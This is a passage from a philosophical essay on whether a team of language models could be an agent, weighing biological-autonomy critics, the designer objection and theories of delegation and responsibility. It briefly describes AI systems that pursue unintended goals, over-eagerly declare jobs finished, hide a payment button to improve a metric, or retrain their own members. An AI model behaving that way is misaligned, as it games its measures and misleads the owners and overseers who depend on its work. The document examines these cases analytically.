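Many biologists would say that needing something doesn't give a cell a goal. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) call biological agency a concept without a research program. They argue that bacteria swim toward sugar because ancestors that did so left more descendants. In their view, natural selection and ordinary feedback mechanisms explain the behaviour, and calling the bacterium an agent adds nothing that an experiment could test. They would reserve the word "agent" for humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex nervous systems.

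One objection is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. Animals reliably progress toward death, and most stay close to the ground, but nobody thinks these are their goals. Defenders of biological autonomy can answer this objection, since neither tendency is a way for an animal to maintain itself.

A harder case is *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. The males mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters kept away from females lived longer. This behaviour makes sense as a way of leaving offspring, but it looks like a malfunction if an animal's goals come from its need to stay alive. Jaeger, discussing self-sacrifice in general, points out that it usually benefits offspring or relatives. That explanation relies on natural selection, so self-maintenance can't be the only source of organisms'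 goals.

This matters for software because training resembles selection in that it strengthens whatever scores well. If selection can give a marsupial an aim that kills it, then aims can come from something other than having something at stake. The critics need a further reason to deny that training could also produce aims. They usually say that the engineer is the real agent, which is a separate argument.

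The checkout team doesn't count as an agent on DiFrisco and Gawne's view either. They think that goals beyond those explained by selection require a mind that can represent them, and that investigators can establish such goals only by asking about them. A language model can answer, but it learned to give such answers from human text, so they are weaker evidence than a person's.

Supporters of biological agency think DiFrisco and Gawne have misread them. The biologist Sonia Sultan told Quanta Magazine in *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that the agency of organisms is a physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire. She also said that whether it is widespread can be tested. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne aimed at too broad a target. The Quanta essay is sympathetic to the idea but says biologists don't yet have a proper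 theory of agency, which would have to explain how organisms determine their goals and how to measure how much agency they have. Since biologists still dispute the biological standard, we should be cautious about using it to exclude anything.

### Three conditions and a team of models

Barandiaran's three conditions for an agent go back to *Defining agency* (2009), which he wrote with Di Paolo and Rohde. Barandiaran and Almendros state them more fully, and base all three on the agent's own activity:

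- *Individuality:* it distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
- *Normativity:* that activity creates norms, which it can meet or fail to meet.
- *Interactional asymmetry:* it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them according to those norms.

The last condition excludes cases where something merely happens to benefit a living thing. A nurse's care may give a patient's body just what it needs, but the nurse is the one acting.

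Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model clearly doesn't meet the condition of individuality. It is hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the fixed weights, the numbers passing through them and the hardware underneath. None of these produces or sustains itself. The model also doesn't meet the condition of normativity, because engineers chose the error score that training reduced. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often identify a mistake in its answer when asked, but doesn't do so unprompted.

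They judge language models less harshly on interactional asymmetry. A plain model reacts to a prompt like a ball rolling down a slope. But a model that reads its own output can partly shape what it reacts to next, and engineers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning, tools and other models.

A team therefore meets this condition better than a single model does. During a long job, most of the prompts that any one member receives come from other members. A team also weakens the evidence about unnoticed mistakes, because the tester, rather than someone outside the team, can tell the programmer to look again. But the underlying objection still holds. A double charge counts as a mistake because the owner and her customers don't want it. And if the owner replaced the tester with a different model, nothing the team does would preserve the old boundary or even detect that it had moved.

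Barandiaran and Almendros don't think that self-maintenance has to be chemical, which gives defenders of emergent agency one possible reply. A person is also a network of habits that keep one another going. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher reads and writes philosophy, and this keeps her a philosopher. The norms she follows when she does this come from that identity and have little to do with her metabolism.

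A team's working routines might form such a network. Suppose the checkout team's notes require it to test every payment change, the tests produce new notes, and the planner uses those notes to justify more tests. An engineer could delete one routine and see whether the others cause the team to rebuild it. If they did, the team would have an identity that its own activity maintains, at least to a small degree. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that human habits develop in a body that is already alive, but they would then have to explain why the living body matters once the habits sustain themselves.

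### Scale and organisation

Jaeger doubts that growth could ever produce agency, which he writes is "not a matter of size or scale". Besides self-manufacture, he relies on a difference in how organisms and computers relate to their physical material, which he calls *embodiment*.

Engineers design computers so that the same software can run on many machines. In a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer, a reading head moves along a tape and follows a table of instructions. People often compare DNA to the tape, but DNA also encodes the enzymes that read it, as if the tape helped to build the head. These enzymes work only after they have folded into shape, which depends on conditions throughout the cell. Jaeger concludes that a cell has no software separable from its hardware.

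Adding more models would not change this. Sixteen agents can write a compiler, but they don't make the chips it runs on. A team might one day design chips and order them from a factory, but Jaeger would count it as an agent only if it did so for goals it already had.

He also distinguishes two kinds of complexity. A program can have *computational complexity*, which corresponds to Bedau's weak emergence. An organism has *organisational complexity* because it builds the constraints that govern its own behaviour, so that new rules appear as it develops. Jaeger adds that an organism's behaviour is unpredictable even in principle. If he means that a complete physical description would not determine what the organism does next, he needs something close to strong emergence, which the rest of the case for biological autonomy does not require.

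A team of models differs from a single model in organisation as well as size, so Jaeger's remark about scale doesn't rule out agency in a team. In the checkout team, the task list constrains the programmer, the code constrains what the tester finds, and the tester's reports constrain the next task list. These constraints form a circle, but a small one, because nothing in it produces the models' weights, the harness or the servers.

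Jaeger accepts that software can imitate closure, and mentions patterns that copy themselves in cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life) and formal systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. He noted that the AI of his day used nothing of the kind. If the checkout team could rewrite its members' prompts, write new tools, and create or retire members, it would determine more of what governs it. Jaeger would still call this an imitation, since he doubts that any simulation can capture everything a living system can do. But his objection would then be about physical self-manufacture rather than organisation in general.

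Horibe and Suzuki think that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, organises itself internally to some extent. It compresses the details of a text into larger units of meaning, which then affect how it processes the details. They call this *structural* self-organisation. They reserve *teleological* self-organisation for organisms, which regulate themselves to serve goals they generate. Their view contradicts Jaeger's claim that the architecture of such models is too flat for higher levels to emerge, but they agree with him that the models' objectives come from outside. A team of models might add further levels of structure without ever becoming self-organising in the teleological sense.

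### What Jaeger predicted about capabilities

Jaeger also predicted what algorithms would be unable to do, and these predictions are easier to check. They rest on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a *small world*, every problem has a defined starting point, a target and a finite set of possible steps, as in chess. Organisms live in a *large world*, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are undefined. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to work out what is relevant. A bacterium can do this because some things matter to its survival. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot work outside the small world its makers defined, because nothing matters to it.

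He therefore expected algorithms to beat people at many well-defined tasks but not to compete with them in using common sense, handling ill-defined problems, changing their frame of reference or setting their own goals.

The machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 doesn't count against his view, because he listed long mathematical proofs among the things that algorithms do well. More open-ended tasks provide better evidence against it. Anthropic's planner had to decide what a person who wanted such a program would care about in order to expand its one-sentence request. The generator that redesigned the museum website changed its frame of reference in a fairly ordinary sense. Barandiaran and Almendros also report that models had already passed several tests of common sense, including some that researchers had designed to be especially hard for them.

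Language models still have odd gaps, such as their near-chance scores on abstract counterfactual questions. But those questions were set in a small world, where every variable and rule was explicit. Models do worse there than at repairing real software, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern Jaeger expected.

On current evidence, Jaeger's predictions about common sense, ill-defined problems and changes of frame were wrong. This removes one support for his argument about intrinsic goals, because he derived the predictions from the claim that nothing can be relevant to a system with nothing at stake. The planner works well enough by using what matters to people, which it gets from the owner's request and from a great deal of human writing. The failed predictions don't refute the argument itself, since a team could handle every problem people gave it and still have no goals of its own.

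The remaining argument is harder to test. Jaeger writes that even the smartest language model will never set its own goals, because by definition it does a task that someone programmed. If that is true by definition, no behaviour could be evidence against it, not even a team of models that kept pursuing an aim nobody had given it.

### History, material and ecosystems

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that organisms also differ from machines in their history and in what they are made of. A flame appears whenever the conditions are right, whereas an organism comes only from an earlier organism. Its history includes its own development and the evolution of its species. Evolution also creates possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand. When fish evolved the swim bladder, for instance, bacteria gained a new place to live.

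More models and more time would give a team more history. Language models even have a kind of ancestry, since engineers sometimes train a small model on examples from a larger one. Barandiaran and Almendros describe this technique, called distillation. It isn't reproduction in Soto and Sonnenschein's sense, because engineers carry it out.

History probably explains how organisms got their organisation, and is not a further requirement for agency. If chemists assembled a bacterium from simple molecules, identical to a natural one, it would have no ancestors, but it would still swim toward sugar and starve without it. It would be strange to call the natural bacterium an agent but not the assembled one.

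Soto and Sonnenschein argue that a hammer can be made of many materials, but an organism's functions are inseparable from its DNA, proteins and membranes. They infer that agency is inseparable from those materials too. They call this inseparability the "radical materiality" of life.

Functionalists disagree, because they hold that a mental property such as agency depends on how a system is organised, so anything with the right organisation has it. Barandiaran and Almendros admit that language models easily count as agents on one such view. On that view, if you read that it will rain and take an umbrella, the important thing is the inference from the forecast to the umbrella, which a language model can also make. But they argue that the view is too generous, because an output is not automatically an action. A theory of agency has to explain why reaching for a bicycle is an action and being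 blown toward it by the wind is not.

That reply shows that functionalists need a good account of action, but it doesn't show that action requires proteins. Jaeger himself thinks that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not its composition. He disagrees with functionalists because the organisation he has in mind includes a system physically making its own parts. His view allows for an agent made of unfamiliar materials, while Soto and Sonnenschein's argument does not. They are right that nobody has built a self-manufacturing machine out of silicon, but this may only reflect the limits of current engineering.

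Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* compares accounts that base agency on how an organism is constituted with *dynamical* accounts, which base it on the pattern of the organism's behaviour. If agency means reaching the same end by different routes as circumstances change, a team of models could be an agent without making any of its own parts.

Soto and Sonnenschein do not consider an ecosystem such as a forest to be an agent, although it is extremely complex and full of agents interacting with one another. Interaction among agents therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole is an agent. Even if the planner, programmer and tester were each agents, we would need a further argument to show that the team was one.

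Soto and Sonnenschein's account suggests why a forest doesn't count as an agent, though they don't explain this themselves. They regard every cell as capable of minimal agency, so the human body is also a community of agents. But the body's parts maintain one another by maintaining the whole. For example, the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart pumps to every organ, including the lungs and the heart. The species in a forest depend on one another much more loosely, and the forest doesn't regulate itself against its surroundings as a body does.

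The checkout team falls somewhere between the two. Its members have specialised jobs and work badly apart, like organs, but none keeps another in existence. If the tester broke down, the programmer would write worse code but would not decay. The team would be more like a body if its members depended on one another to continue existing, but not if it merely gained a hundred more testers.

*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* proposes asking how much more agential a whole is than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent. On this account, a whole gains agency when it relieves conflicts among its parts so that they do more of what they normally do. If the programmer keeps adding retries and the tester keeps rejecting them, and the planner settles the dispute, both get more done and the team scores higher than its members. A forest might also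 score above zero. But the measure doesn't settle whether the team or the forest is agential enough to count as an agent, and Soto and Sonnenschein deny that the forest is.

### The use of chance

Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, look for agency in how organisms use chance, with the immune system as their model. When an unfamiliar germ invades, the body sharply raises the mutation rate in a small region of the DNA that encodes antibodies. This produces many random antibody variants, and the body needs only one that fits the germ well enough.

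Noble and Noble speculate that animals make choices in a similar way. Noise in the nervous system generates options, and the animal compares them with the problem it faces and chooses one that will do. The choice can be rational because the option fits the problem, and also unpredictable because nobody could foresee which options would come up. They compare life to poker rather than chess. A buffalo tries to guess which way a lion will turn while the lion tries to guess what the buffalo expects, and neither has a fixed list of moves.

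Noble and Noble argue that adding randomness to an algorithm would not make it an agent, because humans would have put the randomness there, whereas organisms themselves make use of chance at every level, from the channels in a nerve cell to social life. But they don't rule out artificial agency. They think that if engineers reproduced the whole process, the distinction between natural and artificial would disappear.

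Adding models does more to answer this biological argument than any of the others. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose the planner can't diagnose a fault and asks twenty copies of the programmer for a fix. The tester tries all twenty, and the planner requests variations on the best one. If every fix fails, the planner asks for a hundred. The team has then increased its own variation in response to a problem and selected from the results, much as the immune system does. Models that bargain with one another also have to anticipate what the others will do.

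Noble and Noble could object that people designed this procedure, but no animal designed its own immune system either. They might also object that a computer usually gets its random numbers from a formula, so anyone who knew the starting value could predict them. An engineer could fix that by attaching a device that measures electrical noise, but it would be odd if adding the device turned the team into an agent.

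Their requirement that chance be useful at many levels is more serious, since a team uses chance at only a few. But they don't explain how many levels are enough, or why noise in a nerve cell would matter to agency if the animal could choose equally well without it.

### Machines that need energy

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, accepts the biological standard but thinks machines might meet it. For him, an agent in the strong sense captures energy from its environment and uses it to maintain and reproduce itself. Bacteria did this long before anything on Earth was intelligent, so he worries less about superintelligence than about simple "biodigital agents", machines that could gather energy, copy themselves and spread like zebra mussels. He proposes engineering standards to limit machines that draw energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits of computer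 networks to look for agents that have emerged unnoticed.

Hossaini's examples give little support to this. Digital systems modelled on bees solved counting tasks without any concept of number, and a crude robot from 1998 learned to avoid obstacles. These examples show that simple systems can solve problems that look difficult, but none of the systems fed itself or built a successor. Hossaini acknowledges that there is no framework for judging whether machines could evolve in this way.

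The essays by Hossaini and the Nobles appear largely to restate positions from about 2019 rather than assess the systems of 2026 afresh. De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues (2019), in *Future Threats*, a forum in *The RUSI Journal*, had already discussed whether the danger from machines lay more in agency than in intelligence. Both Nobles, Soto and Sonnenschein took part, so the agreement among these authors is not independent confirmation. The Nobles' 2025 essay cites nothing published after 2018, and Hossaini's cites nothing after 2019 except his own website. Neither essay discusses language models. Soto and Sonnenschein do cite more recent work in biology. Age is not a serious fault in arguments about what all software lacks, but it means that none of these authors considered a team of models that works for days on its own.

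Such a team could come closer to Hossaini's standard if money took the place of food. Suppose the checkout team keeps a small fee from each completed order and has to pay for its own servers. When its income falls, it must find cheaper computing or drop a member, and if the money runs out, it shuts down. A failed checkout would then be bad for the team as well as for the owner.

Jaeger could answer that stopping would not be like dying, because someone might restart the team from saved files, but some bacteria survive for years as inert spores, and nobody concludes from this that an active bacterium has nothing at stake. A stronger objection is that the team would still make none of its own parts and would depend on other people's chip factories and power stations. Soto and Sonnenschein say viruses are not agents, because a virus can do nothing until it enters a cell that does the work for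 it. By that standard, a team that paid its own bills would be more like a virus than a bacterium, because it would depend on the human economy as a virus depends on its host cell.

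## The objection that the human designer is the real agent

Someone who thinks agency doesn't require life could still object that whatever the checkout team does, it does for the people who built it and gave it work. Biologists often combine this objection with the argument from self-maintenance.

Jaeger starts from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of a software agent as a program that acts autonomously "on behalf of an individual or an organization". He grants that a program can have some autonomy, since it may choose among tasks without anyone intervening. But he thinks the action ultimately comes from the people who supplied its instructions, objectives and data. On this view, a program can act only on someone's behalf, and its purpose, like a lawn mower's, comes from people.

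Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether a machine's action had succeeded, the machine or its creator. They conclude that a machine's apparent agency reflects that of the humans who created it, and they attribute any harm AI does entirely to its designers and users.

The argument seems to run as follows:

1. A system is an agent only if it acts on goals of its own.
2. A goal that comes from outside a system is not its own.
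3. All the goals of a team of language models come from outside it.
4. So the team is not an agent.
5. When something that is not an agent appears to act, the people who gave it its goals are the ones acting.
6. So the designers and users are the real agents.

Defenders of functional agency reject the opening premise, so the objection applies mainly to the own-goals claim. Showing that people are acting is also not enough to support the objection, because if the shop owner hired a human programmer, she and the programmer would both be agents.

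The phrase "comes from outside" can mean at least four things:

- *Cause:* something outside the system produced the goal.
- *Control:* someone outside the system can change or cancel the goal now.
- *Service:* the system pursues the goal for someone else's benefit and by that person's standard of success.
- *Answerability:* someone outside the system has to answer for what it does.

The objection assumes that goals from outside are never one's own and that the team's goals all come from outside. It works only if both claims are true under the same meaning of "from outside."

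### Being designed by another mind

If the objection is that the designer caused the model's goals, it also seems to apply to people, since biology and upbringing shape human goals. One reply is that engineers, unlike evolution, had a plan for what they made. This leaves open whether it matters that another mind did the designing.

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) that isolates this factor. In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which fertilised egg would grow into a person who causes it, and assembles that egg, atom by atom, inside a woman. The child, Ernie, becomes a sane and self-controlled adult. Thirty years after Diana made the egg, he thinks carefully, decides a certain action is best, and performs it,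 causing the event Diana wanted.

Mele's *zygote argument* uses this story against compatibilists, who think that people can act freely in a deterministic universe:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible for anything.
2. As regards freedom and responsibility, no significant difference separates Ernie's origin from the origin of any normal human in a deterministic universe.
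3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele is undecided because he isn't sure that Ernie lacks freedom. Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, starts with an ordinary couple instead of a goddess. John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails. Nobody thinks the accident affects whether he is responsible for what he does at thirty. Fischer then supposes that they wanted a child, or wanted a child who would perform this particular action, and correctly believed that conceiving at that moment would ensure it. He can't see how these additions would change Ernie's responsibility, since it depends on how Ernie makes the decision at thirty.

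Fischer adds a case in which a fertility clinic has one zygote to give away. A random-number generator picks Mary, and a robot with no conscious states implants the zygote while she sleeps. If Diana implanted the same zygote instead, with detailed hopes for Ernie's future, it would develop in the same way. Fischer concedes that a reader who starts with Diana can reason in the opposite direction and come to doubt that ordinary people are responsible, and he calls the result a stalemate.

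Some philosophers resist the comparison by claiming that a manipulator makes a difference. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* surveys their views and the problems they face. The typical problem is a variant in which a natural force replaces the manipulator. If lightning happened to assemble the same zygote, Ernie would deliberate in the same way, and it would be strange if he were responsible in that world but not in Diana's. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's judgments about such cases do not support the zygote argument.

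The argument is about freedom and responsibility, which require more than agency does. Even someone who thinks Diana has deprived Ernie of both would probably agree that he has beliefs, wants things and acts on them. So a system can be an agent even if another mind designed it. Engineers also foresee much less than Diana does. Nobody who trained the programmer's model knew that it would attach unique numbers to an online shop's payments.

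The zygote argument makes it hard to cite a designer's intentions as a reason to deny that the checkout team is an agent, but it doesn't show that the team is one. Mele stipulates that Ernie has a normal human mind, and whether a team of models has anything like one is still in dispute.

### Values that a system cannot shed

A better version of the objection concerns how a system acquired its values. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers build a robot with every capacity people usually require for moral responsibility, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible, because the engineers gave it its values.

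They rely on an earlier example of Mele's. Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented, but years of reflection have led her to care more about other things. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long days too, and approves of them when she reflects on her life. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they now have the same psychology in every relevant respect. Beth's new values are *compelled*, meaning roughly that she can't get rid of them and didn't arrange this herself.

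Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values to lose, but Mele extends the idea to an agent that a devil creates with its values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. Even a robot that learns must start with some objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motivation to learn. Its later goals develop from that first objective, which it can't discard.

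Genes and upbringing also shape humans, but Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same.

Proponents of this objection also say that the source of compelled values doesn't have to be an agent. But if a mindless process can compel values, the objection no longer depends on there being a designer. It depends on whether a system can revise the values it started with. Humans can't give up all of theirs either. Most of us couldn't stop minding pain, for example, and we didn't choose to mind it.

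The argument applies less well to language models than to reward-maximising robots. Training uses a reward to shape a model's weights, but the finished model doesn't need to compute that reward when it runs. Training leaves the model with dispositions, which the checkout team can't change because it has no access to the weights. Suppose the owner gave the team that access, and the planner retrained the programmer after noticing that it was too eager to declare jobs finished. The team would then have removed a disposition that came from its engineers. A critic could say that it did so only because of other dispositions from the same engineers, but the mercenary's unease must also have come from something already in him.

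Gudmunsen (2025) disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä. In *Designing responsible agents*, he argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to design. His conclusion leaves open whether anyone has built one.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Training can also produce goals that no designer intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skillfully as before.

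Jaeger thinks that in examples like this, training only disguises who set the goals, because engineers now specify them indirectly, through data and broad objectives, instead of writing them out. He is right about causes, since the engineers chose the levels and the reward, but his argument is less convincing as a claim about whom the program serves. The engineers wanted the program to get the coin, so it wasn't running to the end of the level on their behalf, or on anyone else's.

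The program jumped over whatever stood between it and the end of the level, and "it is trying to get to the end" predicts its behaviour better than "it is trying to get the coin". It therefore has a functional goal that nobody intended. A critic could call this a malfunction, since a clock that runs ten minutes slow doesn't have the goal of showing the wrong time. But the clock doesn't overcome obstacles to stay slow, as the program did to reach the end. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the program could reflect on its goal or had anything at stake in it.

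The premise that all of a system's goals come from outside is true if it means that outside causes produced them, but that is also true of human goals. The premise is doubtful if it means that the goals serve someone outside the system.

### Who designed the checkout team?

A system of interacting models can have many designers, though people who raise this objection usually speak of "the designer" as if there were only one. Suppose the planner runs on one company's model and the programmer on another's. The tester uses a downloadable model that a third company trained and a fourth adapted to find software faults. A freelancer wrote the harness, the shop owner wrote one sentence, and millions of people wrote the text that the models learned from.

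The team most plausibly acts for the owner, but she designed none of it and couldn't explain how a retry works. The companies designed the models but have never heard of her shop. The freelancer decided how the team's members would exchange messages, and had no view about failed payments. If the real agent behind the fix for the double charges must be a person who aimed at that fix, none of these people qualifies. Soto and Sonnenschein partly avoid this problem by naming users as well as designers, but these people share no plan. Many have never communicated, and the companies may be competitors.

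The critic can fairly reply that hundreds of suppliers contribute parts to a car without making it an agent. Having many designers doesn't give a team goals of its own. But it does weaken the objection's final step, from "the team is not an agent" to "the people behind it are the ones acting". The owner acted when she gave the instruction, and the companies acted when they trained and sold their models, but none of them decided to number the payments. If the team didn't decide to either, then perhaps nobody did, and the fix happened without being anyone's action. That position is consistent, but neither Jaeger nor Soto and Sonnenschein defend it.

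### Acting for someone else

In law, an "agent" is someone who acts for another person, called the *principal*, as a lawyer acts for a client or an estate agent for a seller. Serving someone else therefore doesn't rule out being an agent, so anyone who raises the objection has to explain how the team differs from a lawyer.

The lawyer chose her client, presumably for reasons of her own, such as money or sympathy, and she can resign. The team didn't choose the owner and gets nothing from serving her. That difference is real, but choice can't fully explain who counts as an agent. A guide dog didn't choose its work, and people bred and trained it to serve, yet most of us would call it an agent as it leads its owner around a hole in the pavement. The objection therefore can't rest on the fact that the team serves someone. If the dog counts as an agent because it has needs of its own, the objection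 depends on the biological argument. If the lawyer counts because she has reasons, it depends on whether language models have beliefs and desires.

Soto and Sonnenschein's question about who judges success leads to the same conclusion. The tester judges the programmer's code, but by the standard of the owner, who doesn't want angry customers. A student's examiners also set the standard for her essay, but she still writes it herself. If the student differs from the tester, it is because she cares about passing.

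### Separating origin from authority

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates three relations that people often confuse when they call software autonomous. *Goal origin* is where a goal came from. *Ownership* is who keeps the system running and can shut it down. *Retained authority* is whether someone holds a *mandate*, a record that authorises the system to act on their behalf and that they can revoke.

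Ferreira calls an agent *delegated* if it has a mandate and *autonomous* if it has none, even if other people gave it all its goals. A so-called autonomous car is therefore a delegated agent (if it is an agent at all) when its owner picks the destination and can override the trip. An agent whose maker gave it goals but kept no authority over them would be autonomous from the start.

Ownership and authority can belong to different parties. A company might run the checkout team on its servers, while the shop owner gives the team permission to act for her. She can withdraw that permission, and the company can switch the team off.

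Ferreira also describes how authority should pass down a chain of delegation. If $i$ delegates to $j$, then everything $j$ may do must lie within what $i$ granted:

$$B_j \subseteq B_{i \to j}$$

The planner can't let the programmer issue refunds, for example, if the owner never let the planner issue them. Where several parties impose firm limits, the system may do only what all of them allow:

$$B^{\text{allowed}} = \bigcap_{p} B_p$$

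Here $B_p$ is the set of behaviours that party $p$ permits. This suits a team with models from several companies because it includes the limits set by the owner, the companies and the bank, no matter which of them counts as the designer.

An agent can stay within its authority and still serve its principal badly. Ferreira calls the shortfall *agency loss*:

$$L = V_J(b^J) - V_J(b^*)$$

$V_J$ is the value of a behaviour from the standpoint of the mandate, $b^J$ is the best behaviour that the mandate allows, and $b^*$ is what the agent actually did. Suppose the owner hasn't forbidden the team to hide the payment button from customers whose cards often fail. If the team hides it, failed checkouts go down but the loss is large. Ferreira points out that such departures don't require self-interest and can arise because the agent translated the mandate badly into its working goals. An unwelcome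 result is therefore weak evidence that a team has goals of its own.

Ferreira's proposal is purely theoretical, and it rests on a functional definition of agency that Jaeger would reject. But it shows that a person's authority over a system doesn't settle whether the system is an agent, and that "autonomous" in this sense is a poor guide to whose goals a system has. Suppose the shop closes, the owner dies, and the team goes on repairing a checkout that nobody uses. The team seems to become autonomous in Ferreira's sense because nobody is left who can revoke its mandate, but its goal is still the one the owner typed in.

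Comparing this forgotten team with the working team and a hired human programmer shows how far the four meanings of an outside goal can come apart:

| | Hired programmer | Working team | Forgotten team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the goal? | the owner's request | the owner's request and the models' training | the owner's request and the models' training |
| Who can cancel it? | the owner | the owner | nobody with a mandate |
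| Whom does it serve? | the owner, and himself through his wages | the owner | nobody |
| Who answers for the work? | the programmer and the owner | the owner and the companies | whoever now owns the system |

The hired programmer and the working team both get the goal of reducing failed checkouts from outside, in almost all the same ways. Unlike the team, the programmer also has a life of other goals that this one fits into.

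Control matters more when someone uses it continuously. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* distinguishes an android that a person operates from one that a programmer sets up and then leaves alone. If a hidden operator chooses every movement, we should look to the operator for the reasons. The designer objection is correct in that case, and it is worth checking for hidden operators, since people have sometimes turned out to be steering agents that looked spontaneous. But the owner of the shop doesn't choose the team's steps. She could stop the team, as an employer could stop an employee, but the team's actions don't become hers just because she has a power to intervene that she doesn't use.

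### Can software be a moral agent?

Many people who make the designer objection are probably worried about responsibility. They fear that if the team is the agent, the companies behind it can blame the team for what it does.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, argues that artificial systems can be moral agents. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which its state changes. It is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. In their view, an agent is accountable for something if it is the source of it, but being responsible also requires the right mental states. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, is a source of good when it saves lives, but it isn't responsible for that good because it experiences the search as a game.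 A program can likewise be a source of evil, and people can respond by repairing, disconnecting or deleting it.

Deborah Johnson disagreed in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argued that an action must come from an intention to act, which computers don't have. But she didn't consider them neutral tools either, because designers build their intentions into a system, which works together with the intentions of its users. In her view, the retry in the checkout would combine what the engineers built with what the owner wanted, and would have a moral character because of both.

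Neither side thinks that a program bears responsibility as an adult human does. They differ over whether "moral agent" is a good name for a source of harm that has no intentions. Brey (2014) reports that some philosophers wanted to extend the term to artefacts partly because they thought it would help to attribute responsibility to designers, whereas critics fear it would make this harder. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, draws on Dennett to suggest that AI could be an intentional agent without being a moral one, as infants and complex animals are. If that is coherent, calling the team an agent does not take responsibility away from anyone.

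### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) gives the best-known reason to worry that nobody will be responsible. Matthias observed that we normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can predict what it will do after it has learned. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that for some of their actions nobody can fairly be blamed.

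Teams of models seem to make this problem worse. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) describes a difficulty with solving it by pooling people together. If no individual has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, it seems that no collection of individuals has them either.

However, people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out. The shop owner could have predicted that software which rewrites payment code might make expensive mistakes, even though she couldn't have foreseen the double charges. If she let it change the live site without making trial purchases first, she was careless. A company that sells a model for such work without testing it is careless too.

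Designers in other fields already use software that produces designs they didn't foresee, including programs that imitate evolution. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas et al., 2021) compares three accounts of responsibility for AI and argues that all three make the product designers and the software's developers responsible for flaws in what it produces. This narrows Matthias's gap considerably but may not close it, because a careful owner and careful companies could still cause harm that none of them could reasonably have foreseen. In such cases, the law can make someone pay compensation without assigning blame.

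### Who benefits from talk of agency?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, make a political version of the objection. They argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, partly by holding one another to account, rather than a property inside a system. An agent in this sense can influence and plan its behaviour and anticipate how others will react, and others can praise or blame it, recognise its rights and expect it to do its duty.

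They looked for these elements in six influential definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control over behaviour and the ability to plan it, but only one, by the computer scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. They also criticise Chan and colleagues for treating agency as a matter of degree. In their view, talk of "increasing agency" is convenient for companies, which could use it to shift blame from themselves to an opaque neural network. They warn that legal personhood for AI would allow "agency washing", in which companies escape liability for what their products do.

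The incentive is plausible, but Timaite and Castelle argue for it without measuring how companies behave or whether the public goes along. A study they cite in a footnote offers some reassurance, suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Companies can also avoid blame by making the opposite claim, that the model is a mere tool and the user is the one who acted. The shop owner would then have to pay for a fault in a product she couldn't inspect. The designer objection could support this defense well because it emphasizes whoever gave the goal.

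Because their theory makes agency depend on how people treat a system, it also has the awkward consequence that teams of models will become agents once enough people consistently hold them to account, whatever goes on inside them. Timaite and Castelle more or less accept this. They say language models already are agents for researchers who treat them as capable of scheming, whereas Jaeger thinks these researchers are mistaken.

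In 2025, some writers doubted that people could sensibly blame an AI agent, because models didn't keep learning after training. This argument is weaker now that agents keep notes between tasks. If the owner complains about the double charges, the team of agents can record the complaint and test payments more carefully next month. Blame can then serve one of its usual functions, changing later behavior, whether or not the team feels sorry.

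### Agents that other people answer for

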